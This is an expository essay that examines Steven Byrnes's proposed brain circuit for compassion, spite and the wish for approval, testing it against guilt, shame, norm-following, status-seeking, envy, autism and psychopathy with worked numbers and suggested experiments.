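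To look for the dip, experimenters could ask people to attend to their heartbeat and then show a face or an equally sudden picture of an object at unpredictable times. At 75 beats a minute, the heart beats every 0.8 seconds, so a beat will fall within 0.2 seconds after the picture appears on about a quarter of trials, and 400 faces would yield about 100 usable beats. The analysis would have to subtract the brain's ordinary response to the picture and allow for changes in the heart's activity. *EMBODIED RESPONSES TO OTHERS’ PAIN*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports that watching another in pain produces a quick burst of arousal and then a slower heartbeat in rats, and a much weaker version of this response in humans.

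A dip alone would be weak evidence, because any surprising object may draw attention outwards. So the experimenters should also show people faces in pain and measure their reactions, for instance by pupil size, while they attend either to their own heartbeat or to an equally demanding series of tones. The accounts predict different results for this test.

| Account | Heartbeat response just after a face appears | Reaction to a pained face during the heartbeat task, compared with the tone task |
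|---|---|---|
| Transient simulation | Falls, and falls further on trials with a stronger reaction | Weaker |
| Innate or learned response to facial cues | May fall, as it would for any sudden picture | About the same |
| Empathy through sensing one's own bodily reaction | Stays the same or rises | Stronger |

The experimenters could then replace the faces with the written names of friends, mixed with equally familiar words for objects. If just thinking of a person triggers the social attention reflex, the names should produce a larger dip than the object words.

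## Assembling a drive for compassion and approval

A brief signal of how Zoe feels would not by itself make you care about her, because you could use it either to comfort her or to work out which insult would hurt most. Compassion requires a circuit that turns her feelings into a reward for you. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes a "compassion / spite circuit" that combines how good or bad Zoe seems to feel, whether you regard her as a friend or an enemy, and how much the encounter matters to you.

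### The three inputs

Zoe's apparent pleasure or displeasure reaches the circuit through a concept finder, as her stress does. By default this signal reflects how you would feel in her place, so it can be wrong. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes sketches a typical conversation with an eight-year-old who begs him to watch a video-game fight. Byrnes bluntly says he doesn't care but watches anyway, and the boy beams. Byrnes first attributed the boy's reaction to a mistaken belief that other people share one's interests. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he leans towards some kind of cross-talk between thoughts, which might persist even in someone who understood other people well.

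The friend-enemy parameter determines whether Zoe's pleasure feels good or bad to you. If it is positive, you feel that you and Zoe are on the same side. If it is mildly negative, you dislike her, and if it is extremely negative, you attack. Byrnes models it on hunger. One group of hypothalamic neurons is active in a hungry animal, a nearby group is active in a full one, and each inhibits the other. A similar pair of groups for friend and enemy would allow any value in between, and friendship and hatred could still have different side effects.

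Byrnes leaves most of this parameter's calculation to other social instincts, but he suggests that it moves a little towards "friend" when thinking about someone coincides with positive valence. This isn't circular, because a person can acquire positive valence for reasons unrelated to friendship, such as feeding you when you are hungry. A short-term predictor can then store the result, so you still regard the person as a friend after the meal.

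Phasic arousal, a jump in alertness that lasts about a second or less, sets the size of the reward. You may feel equally warm towards your neighbour and your boss, but you react more strongly to your boss's frown because more depends on it. Byrnes thinks some causes of the jump are innate, such as eye contact or a tall person who could win a fight. Others are learned, such as the sight of someone who can fire you. The circuit uses your own arousal here, not the concept finder's estimate of Zoe's.

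### The circuit as a product

Byrnes describes the circuit in words and diagrams. As an illustration, his account could become this pseudocode:

```
each time the social attention reflex fires:
    p = how good or bad the other person seems to feel   (-1 to 1)
    f = friend-enemy value during this thought           (-1 to 1)
    a = jump in one's own arousal                        (0 to 1)
    reward = f * a * p
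```

In symbols, r = f × a × p. Byrnes treats arousal as a multiplier and says the circuit fires hardest when arousal and friendship are both high, but he doesn't commit to an exact formula.

Suppose your boss scores 0.5 as a friend, your arousal is 0.8 and she seems pleased at 0.6. Multiplying these gives a reward of 0.24. A neighbour you like equally well, who is equally pleased but raises your arousal only to 0.2, gives you 0.06. If a rival scores −0.5 and is suffering at −0.6, with your arousal at 0.8, the two minus signs cancel and the reward is again 0.24, which is schadenfreude. If the rival cheered up to 0.6, you would get −0.24 and have a motive to spoil his mood.

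Byrnes uses the multiplication to explain sociopathy. If someone's arousal hardly rises around other people, the circuit produces almost nothing, whatever the other two values are. Arousal doesn't multiply hunger, so that person still wants to eat as much as anyone.

Strangers are harder to explain. Byrnes sets the parameter at about zero for a stranger until you find some way to judge them, which makes the product about zero too, yet people do help a stranger who falls off a bicycle. Perhaps the parameter starts slightly above zero for most people, or seeing someone hurt quickly raises it, or a different drive makes people help.

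The formula also needs a correction at very high arousal. Byrnes thinks being overwhelmed is unpleasant in itself, because the Steering Subsystem treats a high-stakes situation as bad unless it has evidence that it is good. One way to write this is

r = f × a × p − c × max(0, a − a₀),

where a₀ is the level at which arousal becomes overwhelming and c determines how unpleasant any excess is.

### Why the same circuit would reward being liked

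The product doesn't show whether Zoe is pleased with you or with her lunch, so this circuit seems to lack information that a wish to be liked would need. Byrnes argues that the timing makes up for this.

While Zoe talks to you, your social attention reflex may fire once a second or more, and her eye contact raises your arousal. She is probably also thinking about you, so the feelings you notice in her are often about you. If most of the reward comes with the thought "she's pleased with me", you will come to want her to be pleased with you, much as a child comes to want cake. Byrnes calls this Approval Reward.

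A reader asked how a brainstem that doesn't understand words could tell that Zoe's "hey" was meant for you. Byrnes replied that it doesn't have to, because some sounds and movements attract anybody's attention and Zoe has learned to use them. If you miss the first "hey", she moves closer and says it louder, waves, or pokes you. Your name gets your attention because one of your predictors has learned to respond to it.

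This account might explain why speaking to an audience can be terrifying while news of a distant earthquake leaves many readers unmoved. A speaker can make eye contact with one listener after another, which triggers the circuit each time. A reader has only an abstract thought about the victims, which triggers it weakly if at all.

According to *Reputation Management in Children on the Autism Spectrum*, people give more to charity when somebody is watching. Approval Reward predicts this, but it is weak evidence for an innate drive. People prefer partners with a reputation for cooperating, so donors could have learned that being generous benefits them.

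Byrnes used to think you want to be admired by the people you admire. He now thinks you want it from anyone whose company feels important, unless you see them as an enemy, so a compliment from a boss you only mildly like can still feel great. His nine-year-old, for example, craves his parents' admiration but cared very little about that of a four-year-old who idolised him. In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an older post on the subject, saying that very little of it was still worth reading.

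### One circuit, two kinds of people

If one circuit produces both compassion and the wish for approval, people with a lot of one should tend to have a lot of the other. But Byrnes has the impression that the two vary somewhat independently. He attributes this to how often the circuit fires in different situations.

He imagines a woman called Phoebe who barely reacts to people at the edge of her vision, but reacts reliably when they look at or speak to her. Omar, by contrast, notices everyone around him but finds eye contact too intense and usually avoids it. The table uses invented numbers to show how often the circuit might fire if each of them had 200 encounters with friends who were attending to something else and 100 with friends who were attending to them.

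| Person | Friend attending to something else | Friend attending to them | Share of firings that could teach a wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoebe | 10 of 200 | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| Omar | 120 of 200 | 30 of 100 | 20% |

If each firing has the same effect on learning, Phoebe learns nine times as much about being liked as about her friends' general happiness, while Omar learns four times as much about his friends' general happiness as about being liked. The product is the same in both brains, but Phoebe and Omar differ in how readily the reflex fires and how they react to eye contact, so they share only the last step of the mechanism.

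Byrnes predicts, without having checked, that people with low arousal, such as extraverts and thrill-seekers, will care more about status relative to compassion. But he also says that sociopaths have low arousal and little of either motive. For both claims to hold, extraverts' arousal must be too low for them to respond to a face in the crowd but high enough for them to respond to eye contact.

### Four kinds of reward

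In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward.

| | The other person is attending to something else | The other person is attending to you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: you want your friends to be happy and not to suffer. | Approval Reward: you want your friends to like you, be impressed by you and give you credit. |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you want your enemies to suffer and not to be happy. | Provocation Reward: you want to pick fights with your enemies. |

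These are names for groups of situations in which a single circuit fires. Byrnes finds it elegant that one circuit could do so much, but admits that there was no particular reason to expect this and that evolution could just as easily have built two, three or seven.

Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward can conflict. If a pill could reliably cure unhappiness, Sympathy Reward would give you some motive to slip it into a miserable friend's drink. Approval Reward would discourage you, because you can imagine how your friend would feel about you afterwards.

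A reward can also come when you are alone. If someone important made a confusing remark an hour ago and you only now realise it was a compliment, you feel the pleasure now.

### A drive to be feared

Psychologists distinguish two routes to high rank, prestige (being admired) and dominance (being feared). In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes suggested that people have separate innate drives to be admired and to be feared, each much stronger in some people than in others. He now derives the drive to be admired from the compassion / spite circuit and proposes a parallel circuit for the drive to be feared.

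This circuit would use a concept finder that has learned from your own fear and urge to submit. When the social attention reflex fires, the finder's output s indicates how frightened or submissive the other person seems, and arousal a again scales it, so r = a × s. Such a drive has an obvious evolutionary advantage, because an animal whose rivals submit gets first choice of food and mates without having to fight.

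Byrnes found one way for the circuit to misfire. If a bully threatens you and your friend, the circuit would reward you when your friend submits to the bully. He suggests turning the circuit off while you are afraid yourself.

A similar difficulty arises when a friend is afraid of you. Suppose the friend has a value of 0.5 on the friend-enemy parameter, your arousal is 0.8, and the friend's fear is strong (s = 0.6) and equally unpleasant (p = −0.6). The compassion / spite circuit gives −0.24 and the fear circuit gives 0.48, so you would enjoy frightening your friends. To prevent this, the fear circuit would need less than half the weight of the compassion / spite circuit, or its own connection to the friend-enemy parameter.

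### Does the friend-enemy parameter explain too much?

The theory depends heavily on a parameter that switches people between kindness and cruelty, and Byrnes says he hasn't worked out in detail how the brain sets it. In a comment under *Social drives 2*, he imagines two sisters whose parents will order only one kind of food. Alice wants pizza and Beth wants sushi. Alice starts to regard Beth as an enemy because Beth is making her evening worse.

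A reader of *Social drives 1* raised cases in which we don't see someone consistently as a friend or an enemy, such as admiring a rival's courage or pitying a wounded enemy soldier while still opposing his cause. Byrnes answered that the friend-or-enemy parameter depends on which aspect of the person you are thinking about. If you say that Genghis Khan's killings were catastrophic but that he was a talented leader, he thinks Khan changes from enemy to friend halfway through the sentence. You can switch between the two within a second or two, but you can't feel both at once. Because attention is partly voluntary, you have some choice about which way to see someone.

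This much flexibility lets the theory explain almost any reaction after the fact, because f can be calculated from the reaction itself, as f = r ÷ (a × p). If someone suffers at −0.4, your arousal is 0.5 and you feel slightly bad about it, at −0.1, then f is 0.5. If you felt slightly pleased instead, at 0.1, f would be −0.5, and the theory would fit just as well. The reader complained that Byrnes seemed to be adding parts to his model as he went. Byrnes said he was acutely aware of the risk of "post-hoc storytelling" and described much of his answer as low-confidence brainstorming.

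The product makes a testable prediction if the parameter f stays constant for a while. At the same level of arousal, a person's joy and equally intense misery should affect you equally strongly, in opposite directions. Researchers could estimate f from your reactions to someone's small losses in a game, then use it to predict your reactions to the same person's wins.

The reader proposed another test, which would record activity in the cheek and brow muscles while prompts drew attention alternately to someone's admirable and blameworthy qualities. If admiration and condemnation can't coexist, smiles and frowns should alternate. Byrnes doubts such experiments are worth doing, because participants may be thinking about something else, and two expressions could overlap on the face even if the neurons behind them alternate. These objections are reasonable, but without some measure other than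 the reaction itself, the parameter could hardly be shown to be wrong.

Animal evidence so far, such as Ben-Ami Bartal's experiments with trapped rats, supports only the friendly half of the range. Byrnes has found no evidence either way on whether rats make flexible plans to hurt rats they hate. Rats do threaten and attack each other, but they use fixed postures and movements that don't require a reward for another rat's suffering.

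### Does the account of autism fit the data?

Omar resembles Byrnes's description of many autistic people. Byrnes thinks their arousal rises easily, so they respond to a distant voice or a figure at the edge of vision, but avoid eye contact because it overwhelms them. Their wish for approval should therefore be unusually weak compared with their compassion.

Byrnes bases this on Henry and Kamila Markram's theory, set out in *The intense world theory*, that autism comes from overreactive local circuits, mainly in the neocortex and amygdala. In *The Intense World Theory of Autism*, Byrnes writes that nearly everything he had found about the theory was positive, and he asks readers for substantive criticism. Remington and Frith (2014) had welcomed the theory's biological basis and its more positive view of autism, but they titled their article *Intense world theory raises intense worries*.

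An experiment on flattery partly supports his prediction. In *Diminished Social Motivation Negatively Impacts Reputation Management*, children rated pictures and then rated them again in front of an experimenter who said she had drawn one. Typically developing children raised their ratings by about one point, while autistic children did not. Unlike him, the researchers attribute this difference to autistic children being less interested in social contact to begin with. Children who reported enjoying social interaction more also flattered more.

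However, the autistic adults in *Camouflaging in an everyday social context* strongly wanted to connect with people, and hid their autistic traits because they believed others would then value their company. *Reputation Management in Children on the Autism Spectrum* describes the evidence as mixed on whether autistic children care about their reputation.

Byrnes's theory could accommodate either result. He attributes narcissistic personality disorder to unusually strong arousal at receiving attention, and thinks an even stronger reaction produces autism by leading a person to avoid attention. In the corrected formula, with c = 2 and a₀ = 0.7, an admiring look from a friend (f = 0.5, p = 0.6) is worth 0.21 at an arousal of 0.7, but −0.13 at 0.9. So a small increase in arousal can turn a craving for approval into avoidance. To test this, researchers would have to measure compassion, approval-seeking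 and arousal during eye contact in the same people, and check whether approval-seeking first rises with arousal and then falls.

### Why not look away?

If a friend's suffering hurts you, the easiest way to feel better is to stop thinking about your friend. *Social drives 1* lists several ways sympathy can fail, which correspond to parts of the formula. The reflex doesn't fire if you ignore someone, notice only their deformities, or think of them as an automaton. Seeing them as an enemy reverses f, seeing them as unimportant reduces a, and persuading yourself that they are fine changes p. Each of these brings relief, so Byrnes expects people to drift towards them, and he uses this to explain some dehumanisation.

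If you know that Sally is unhappy, you can't just decide to believe otherwise, because the brain learns beliefs based on how well they predict, rather than how pleasant they are. Leaving the room may not be enough either, because knowing that a friend is in pain can hurt wherever you are, as long as you keep thinking about it.

As a rough calculation, suppose f is 0.5, a is 0.8 and a friend is suffering at −0.6. Each thought of her then gives you a reward of −0.24, so if helping her takes ten such thoughts, the total is −2.4. If she then feels mildly good, at 0.3, each later thought of her gives you 0.12, and you need 20 of them to offset the earlier loss. Forgetting about her gives you 0, so on these numbers Sympathy Reward alone favours looking away.

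Byrnes thinks anxiety helps keep people from avoiding a suffering friend, because it forces their attention back to the problem. If you left and the worry returned 20 times at half strength, the total displeasure would also be 2.4, and you would miss the pleasure of seeing your friend recover. He adds that love and a more general drive to think about and interact with people may also keep the friend in mind.

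Byrnes also gives Approval Reward a large role, since it is pleasant to imagine others admiring your compassion. This would explain why people often feel better after helping than they did before they noticed the problem, which relief alone can't explain. The account assumes that people admire compassion, and they have a selfish reason to, because everyone learns that people who can't bear to see them suffer make useful friends. Byrnes thinks we look for this trait in how people behave around someone in trouble. That may be why people blame someone who chats calmly with Bob and leaves him in difficulty more than someone who never met him.

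Whether people help also depends on how much another person's suffering hurts them. Byrnes compares this to litter in a park. You might pick up a single piece, but if someone had dumped a skipful of rubbish, you would sit somewhere else. On this view, people who feel very little and people who feel far too much may both fail to help. One reader of *Social drives 2* reported hardly any concern for others but a very strong need to be liked, and recalled finding empathy exhausting and miserable when younger. In the first second after seeing someone in pain, people who feel too much should show a large jump in arousal before looking away, while people who feel very little should show almost none.

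## Checking the drives against guilt, envy, status-seeking and norm-following

Byrnes designed his circuit to produce compassion, spite and the wish to be liked, so pride, guilt, norm-following, status-seeking and envy are a harder test of it. Explaining some of these requires assumptions beyond the circuit, and envy seems to need an input that the circuit lacks.

### How approval turns into pride

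People feel proud even when nobody is there to praise them. Suppose your friends love baggy jeans. When one of them grins at yours, you get Approval Reward, but you also feel a bit of pride when you put the jeans on alone at home. *Social drives 2* treats that pride as a consequence of the Approval Reward.

A learned predictor can set off an innate reaction without its usual trigger, as when a friend tells you there is a spider behind you. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes adds a reason for brains to work this way: if only the sight of a spider felt bad, an animal would soon learn to stop the feeling by closing its eyes. Imagining a friend's approval likewise produces a real reward, though a much weaker one than seeing the friend grin.

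This reward takes no effort and arrives at once. Byrnes thinks nearly everyone is addicted to it, and wouldn't be surprised if some people thought about how they look to others 10,000 times a day, or about once every six seconds over 16 waking hours. People's thoughts about themselves therefore come to feel good or bad largely depending on what their friends admire. Someone whose friends love the outdoors will see a solitary walk as what she truly wants, and reading in bed as a bad habit that gets in the way. If her friends were bookish, she would see the two the other way round, even if both urges were just as strong as before.

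Byrnes's evidence is mostly introspective. When someone important compliments one of his posts, he gets a strong urge to reread it, and he thinks he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph. He adds that people often don't notice doing this, which makes the figure of 10,000 almost impossible to check by asking them. Keise Izuma and colleagues (2010) scanned people who were deciding whether to give money to charity. The ventral striatum, which responds to rewards, was most active before people gave in front of observers or kept the money with no one watching. A real audience evidently matters a lot, but the experiment doesn't show that an imagined one matters at all.

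Sznycer (2019) argues instead that pride is a distinct adaptation that evolved to make people pursue and advertise achievements that lead others to value them more. His surveys in 16 countries found that people expect to feel proudest of the traits that others in their country value most. Both accounts predict this, so the finding doesn't help us choose between them.

### Guilt and shame

According to Emotion Researcher's *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt*, people usually feel guilty about particular things they did that broke a moral or social standard, and for which they take responsibility. Shame has more to do with looking bad to others. Guilty people tend to apologise and repair the damage, while ashamed people tend to hide.

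Responsibility is a problem for the compassion / spite circuit because r = f × a × p has no term for it. Suppose coffee ruins your friend's laptop and her suffering gives a p of −0.6. If f is 0.5 and your arousal, a, is 0.8, then r is −0.24 whether you or a waiter spilled the coffee. The extra pain of having spilled it yourself has to come from her anger at you, real or imagined.

Hongbo Yu and colleagues (2014) measured something like this extra sting. Participants and their partners estimated numbers of dots, and the partner faced a painful shock if either of them got it wrong. Participants felt guiltier, and took on more of the partner's pain, when the mistake was theirs alone than when both had made one. Sympathy can't explain the difference, because the partner faced the same pain in both cases. Imagined blame can explain it, as Byrnes's theory implies, but then the difference should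 shrink if the partner can never find out who made the mistake.

Sznycer's account makes a different one. He thinks guilt evolved to remedy occasions when we have given too little weight to the welfare of someone valuable to us. As a simple formula, you act if

b − w × c > 0,

where b is your benefit, c is the other person's cost and w is the weight you give them. Guilt raises w. It should do so even when the victim will never know, because you have still undervalued them.

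Shame fits Approval Reward much better. Theresa Robertson and colleagues (2018) had people contribute to a shared pot, then told them at random that the others did or didn't want to keep them in the group. Rejection made people more ashamed, but having contributed little did not. Even the most generous contributors tended to feel shame when rejected. A circuit that responds to other people's displeasure should produce this pattern, since it can't detect whether the displeasure is deserved.

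Because eye contact raises arousal, the circuit also gives ashamed people a reason to look away. If a friend's disapproval is −0.6 and looking at the floor lowers your arousal from 0.9 to 0.3, the penalty falls from −0.27 to −0.09. Byrnes acknowledges that covering one's face might instead be a separate innate reaction or a custom.

But this makes guilt harder to explain, because avoiding the person you have wronged would bring the same relief. Ilona de Hooge and colleagues (2007) found that guilt made otherwise selfish players more cooperative in a game, while shame did not. Byrnes could describe guilt as a mixture of Sympathy Reward and fear of blame, in which sympathy produces the wish to repair the harm. That is plausible, but the explanation will fit almost any result until someone specifies the proportions.

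People also feel guilty about things that nobody will ever discover. Byrnes explains that this happens because the situation resembles earlier ones in which they got caught. He compares it to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Knowing that the spider can't get out doesn't immediately stop the anxiety. If he is right, secret guilt should fade as people repeatedly get away with things. Neil Garrett and colleagues (2016) gave people repeated chances to mislead a partner for their own gain. The lies grew, and the amygdala responded less and less to them. This fits his explanation, although most emotional responses weaken with repetition anyway.

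### Psychopathy as a test case

Byrnes thinks people diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder fall into two main groups. One has something like an anger disorder, and the other, which he calls sociopaths, has unusually low arousal. In the second group, shame and pride should be as weak as compassion, since all three depend on the circuit.

He uses this to explain two observations he already knew about. The first comes from the psychologist Martha Stout, who regards frequent appeals for pity as a telltale sign of a sociopath. He argues that asking for pity is an effective tactic with no downside for someone with hardly any Approval Reward. The second, which he added in May 2026, is that at least some sociopaths seem to lack a stable sense of self, as one might expect if self-image grows out of imagined approval.

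Laboratory studies give the low-arousal theory mixed support. Niels Birbaumer and colleagues (2005) repeatedly showed people certain faces and then applied painful pressure. Psychopathic men knew which faces meant pain, but showed no skin response in anticipation of it. But James Blair and colleagues (1997) found that psychopathic prisoners sweated less than other prisoners at pictures of people in distress, and about as much at threatening pictures. If their arousal were generally low, both responses should have been weak. Blair attributes the difference to a specific insensitivity to other people's distress.

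Attention also seems to matter. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned psychopathic offenders while they watched films of hands caressing or hitting each other. Brain areas involved in the men's own touch and emotion responded less than they did in other men, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers asked the offenders to feel with the people in the films. Byrnes's circuit could produce this result if the social attention reflex fired too rarely in these men. That fault would be different from low arousal and would explain Blair's result better.

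The theory also doesn't easily explain sociopaths who like to dominate people. Byrnes told a reader that the drive to be feared may be strong in some of them. But in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, arousal scales this drive as it does the others, so low arousal should weaken it too. Perhaps these people seek dominance for what it gets them, or perhaps the drive doesn't depend on arousal in the way he described.

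### Following norms

Approval Reward explains norm-following fairly directly. People want their friends and idols to think well of them, so they do what those people consider proper, which could mean being honest, ruthless or good at skateboarding. They are selective about whose norms they adopt. Byrnes notes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds but ignore the norms of 40-year-olds or break them on purpose. He thinks rebels are nearly always following norms too, perhaps those of a film character or a historical figure.

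This claim of selectivity could have proved false. Izuma and Ralph Adolphs (2013) asked students to rate T-shirts, then showed them ratings that supposedly came from fellow students or from sex offenders. The students' ratings later moved towards those of their fellow students and away from those of the offenders. A friend-enemy parameter would produce this reversal, but so would a general preference for consistency, which would make people uncomfortable sharing tastes with someone they despise.

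Brain scans suggest that the brain responds to disagreeing with a group much as it does to a disappointing reward. Vasily Klucharev and colleagues (2009) scanned women who rated faces for attractiveness and then saw a group's supposed ratings. When the group disagreed, activity rose in part of the medial frontal cortex and fell in the ventral striatum. Women with a stronger response were more likely to move towards the group's opinion later. In a 2011 follow-up, dampening this frontal area with magnetic stimulation reduced conformity.

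Rongjun Yu and Li Chen (2015) warn that extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the average, which can look like conformity. This drift is less likely to explain the stimulation result, because it should affect people with and without stimulation alike. None of these experiments shows whether disagreement is innately unpleasant or became unpleasant because it caused trouble in the past, since ordinary learning from punishment would produce the same signal.

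Joseph Henrich has a more elaborate view, in which evolution gave humans a psychology specifically for norms, including a tendency to copy successful people. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes objects that such instincts are at the wrong level for a neural circuit. He thinks copying comes mostly from a general mechanism that spreads the value of one thing to whatever people associate with it. If a singer you adore suggests a bar, it immediately seems wonderful. If a girl despises a classmate, she may hate the way the classmate walks and start walking differently.

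In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes also rejects the idea that people inherit a psychology of rules, and defines normativity by behaviour, such as complying with rules, enforcing them and commenting on them. In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, Westra and Andrews note that existing theories appeal to mechanisms as varied as prediction errors, reinforcement learning, shared intentions and special adaptations. If several of these contribute, Approval Reward could be real without explaining most norm-following.

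### Enforcing norms

People also punish those who break norms, even when the offence does no harm. Byrnes's original explanation was that if your friends admire honesty, criticising a liar helps them associate you with honesty. A reader objected that this works only if people already know that punishing someone shows what you value. If nobody had ever punished anyone, nobody would expect approval for it, and the practice would never start. Sympathy for victims could lead people to start punishing harmful offences, but it doesn't explain why they punish harmless ones, such as dressing unfashionably.

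Byrnes replied that the practice could start with ordinary conflicts, like the sisters' quarrel over pizza or sushi. Everyone sees such quarrels and learns that people who are angry at someone usually dislike what that person does. Suppose Carol admires Doris, who loves baggy jeans, and Ella wears skinny ones. If Carol mocks Ella, perhaps without even feeling angry, Doris will infer that Carol favors baggy jeans, and Carol can enjoy Doris's approval.

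This reply is reasonable, but it requires a lot of learning, and children start enforcing norms early. Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues (2008) showed two- and three-year-olds a simple new game. A puppet then announced that it would play and did something else. The three-year-olds often protested, sometimes by stating the rule, and the two-year-olds protested less explicitly. They objected much less to the same action when it wasn't supposed to be part of the game. Marco Schmidt and colleagues (2016) found that three-year-olds protested even after seeing an adult do something just once, without any teaching.

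Henrich's theory explains these results best because, according to it, children expect there to be rules and want to enforce them. Learning from punishment alone explains them less well, since nobody had punished anyone for playing the game wrongly. For that explanation to work, children would have to generalise from the many times adults have corrected them.

On Byrnes's account, a three-year-old who objects when someone plays a game wrong must have learned what anger reveals about people's preferences, assume that somebody wants the game played properly, and expect approval for objecting. Three years may be long enough for this. But his account predicts that children will protest less when no one they want to impress can hear them, and that they will start protesting at a later age if they have seen few people get angry at each other. The first prediction is hard to refute, because he can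 always say that a child who protests anyway is imagining approval.

### Status

Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson argue in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018) that people often act for status and other selfish reasons while giving nobler ones, and that they hide their real motives even from themselves. Byrnes accepts that people want prestige, but rejects the ideas that status is an innate goal and that we evolved an instinct for self-deception.

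His objection to an innate goal of status is another form of the symbol grounding problem. One person wants to be a film star, another a classical musician, and a child wants to sit with the popular kids at lunch. An observer can call all of these status, but they share no look or sound that a genetically built circuit could detect. The aspiring film star may not even have a concept of status. A circuit that detects a pleased person who is paying attention to you is much easier to build, and it would lead to all three ambitions.

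Byrnes argues against evolved self-deception by imagining a programmer who is asked to edit an image classifier's training code so that the classifier ends up confused only about the tyres of one car. No such edit exists, because the code contains nothing about tyres. The argument is good if the cortex learns from scratch, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that. Byrnes also accepts that ordinary wishful thinking exists, which could produce much of what Simler and Hanson describe.

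In everyday life, the two views are hard to tell apart. Suppose you bring Zoe good news. If people pursue prestige itself, you look forward to Zoe thinking more highly of you later. Byrnes thinks you look forward to her being happy when you tell her, and that her higher opinion is a bonus. He calls this a minor dispute because both views predict that you will tell her. The views are easier to distinguish when someone stands up for a principle and expects only scorn. Pride can explain this, whereas a status theory can explain it only if some audience will eventually be impressed.

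Rank can also come from dominance, as when you follow your boss's orders because she might fire you. Joey Cheng and colleagues (2013) gave groups of strangers a problem to solve together and found that both dominant and prestigious members had more influence than others, although people didn't particularly like the dominant ones. This fits Byrnes's separate drives to be liked and to be feared, but it also fits a single desire for rank that people pursue by whichever method works.

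Another finding is hard to explain with Approval Reward. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked people to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the lower income. Approval isn't relative in this way, because everyone in a group can approve of everyone else.

Byrnes could answer that influence *is* relative. *Social status part 2/2* models an interaction between two people whose shares of leading must add up to 100%. If both want 60%, they conflict, whatever their reasons. People could therefore learn to care about rank because of what it gets them. Whether comparison is learned or built in is also central to envy.

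### Envy

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives envy no circuit of its own. The obvious way to produce it is to make the friend-enemy parameter negative, so that another person's happiness feels bad. But this doesn't depend on what you have yourself. Byrnes's crude envy rule from 2022 did, since it applied only when you were unhappy yourself. One way to put numbers on it is

e = −max(0, −h) × max(0, p),

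where h is your own happiness at that moment and p is the other person's. The table compares this with the sign flip. The winner's happiness is always 0.6 and your arousal is 0.8. A rival has a friend-enemy value of −0.5 and a friend has 0.5. Thinking about a prize you wanted and lost puts you at −0.5, and a prize you don't care about leaves you at 0.

| What happens | Compassion / spite circuit | Envy rule | Sum |
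|---|---|---|---|
| A rival wins the prize you wanted | −0.24 | −0.30 | −0.54 |
| A rival wins a prize you don't care about | −0.24 | 0 | −0.24 |
| A friend wins the prize you wanted | 0.24 | −0.30 | −0.06 |

With only the sign flip, you are simply delighted for your friend, whichever prize it is. Adding the envy rule makes you mind more about the prize you wanted, and your friend's success is bittersweet.

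Hidehiko Takahashi and colleagues (2009) tested something close to the first two rows. Nineteen people in a scanner read about fictional students. They felt more envy toward a student who was better than them at things they cared about than toward one who was better at things they didn't. Stronger envy went with more activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. Because envy depended on how much people cared about the comparison, a fixed sign flip isn't enough to explain it.

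When misfortune then struck the student they envied, participants' ventral striatum became active, more so in those whose cingulate had responded strongly to envy. A negative friend-enemy value would explain this link, because it makes a person's success painful and their failure pleasant. Social comparison would also explain it, since misfortune narrows the gap between the participant and the student. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing a misfortune that leaves the gap unchanged, such as a toothache. If the friend-enemy value is negative, people should enjoy the student's toothache anyway. The experiment was small, and the cingulate responds to many things besides envy.

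Byrnes could keep his circuit unchanged by letting the friend-enemy value drop whenever you think about the lost prize. But then you should also enjoy your friend's toothache at that moment, which seems unlikely. It would be simpler to add your own current state as an input, which *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* already lists among the signals that a social circuit could use. The cortex would do the comparing by making you unhappy at the thought of what you lack, and the innate part would only have to detect your unhappiness together with someone else's pleasure.

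In *Social Emotions Are Governed by a Common Grammar of Social Valuation*, Scrivner, Sznycer and colleagues treat envy as a distinct evolved program, alongside guilt, shame and pride. If humans evolved to compare what they have with what others have, other primates might do the same.

In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported that capuchin monkeys often refused a piece of cucumber after seeing a partner get a grape for the same task. Peter Roma and colleagues (2006) argued that the monkeys were simply frustrated because they expected grapes. Jan Engelmann and colleagues (2017) found that chimpanzees refused food more often when a person handed it out than when a machine did, but no more often when another chimpanzee was present, so they seemed to be disappointed in the person. A 2024 meta-analysis by Oded Ritov and colleagues, covering 18 species and more than 60,000 observations,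 found no good evidence that animals refuse food because others get more. Brosnan and de Waal's group maintains that the effect depends on the animals having to work for their food. Still, the case for an evolutionarily ancient circuit that compares an animal's own rewards with those of others now looks weak.

Children do object to getting less. Peter Blake and colleagues (2015) let children in seven societies accept or reject a division of sweets, where rejecting it left both children with nothing. In all seven, children came to reject offers that gave them less than the other child, though at different ages. Economists describe this with a formula such as

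U = x − α × max(0, y − x),

where x is your share, y is the other child's and α is how much you mind having less. An offer of one sweet for you and four for the other child is worth 1 − 3α, so you should reject it if α is more than a third. The unmodified compassion / spite circuit doesn't predict these refusals unless the other child has already become an enemy.

The children's results fit both a built-in comparison of shares and Byrnes's rule about one's own unhappiness. Experimenters could tell the two explanations apart by cheering some children up beforehand with an unrelated treat. If Byrnes's rule is right, those children should accept more of the unfair offers. If the children are comparing shares, the treat should not change their choices.

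## Locating the circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem

If the compassion / spite circuit exists, it should be possible to find the neurons that implement it, but nobody has done so yet. Neuroscientists have found cells in mice that control parenting, fighting and the need for company, and any candidate for Byrnes's circuit would have to pass the tests used to identify those cells.

### Tying cells to a behaviour

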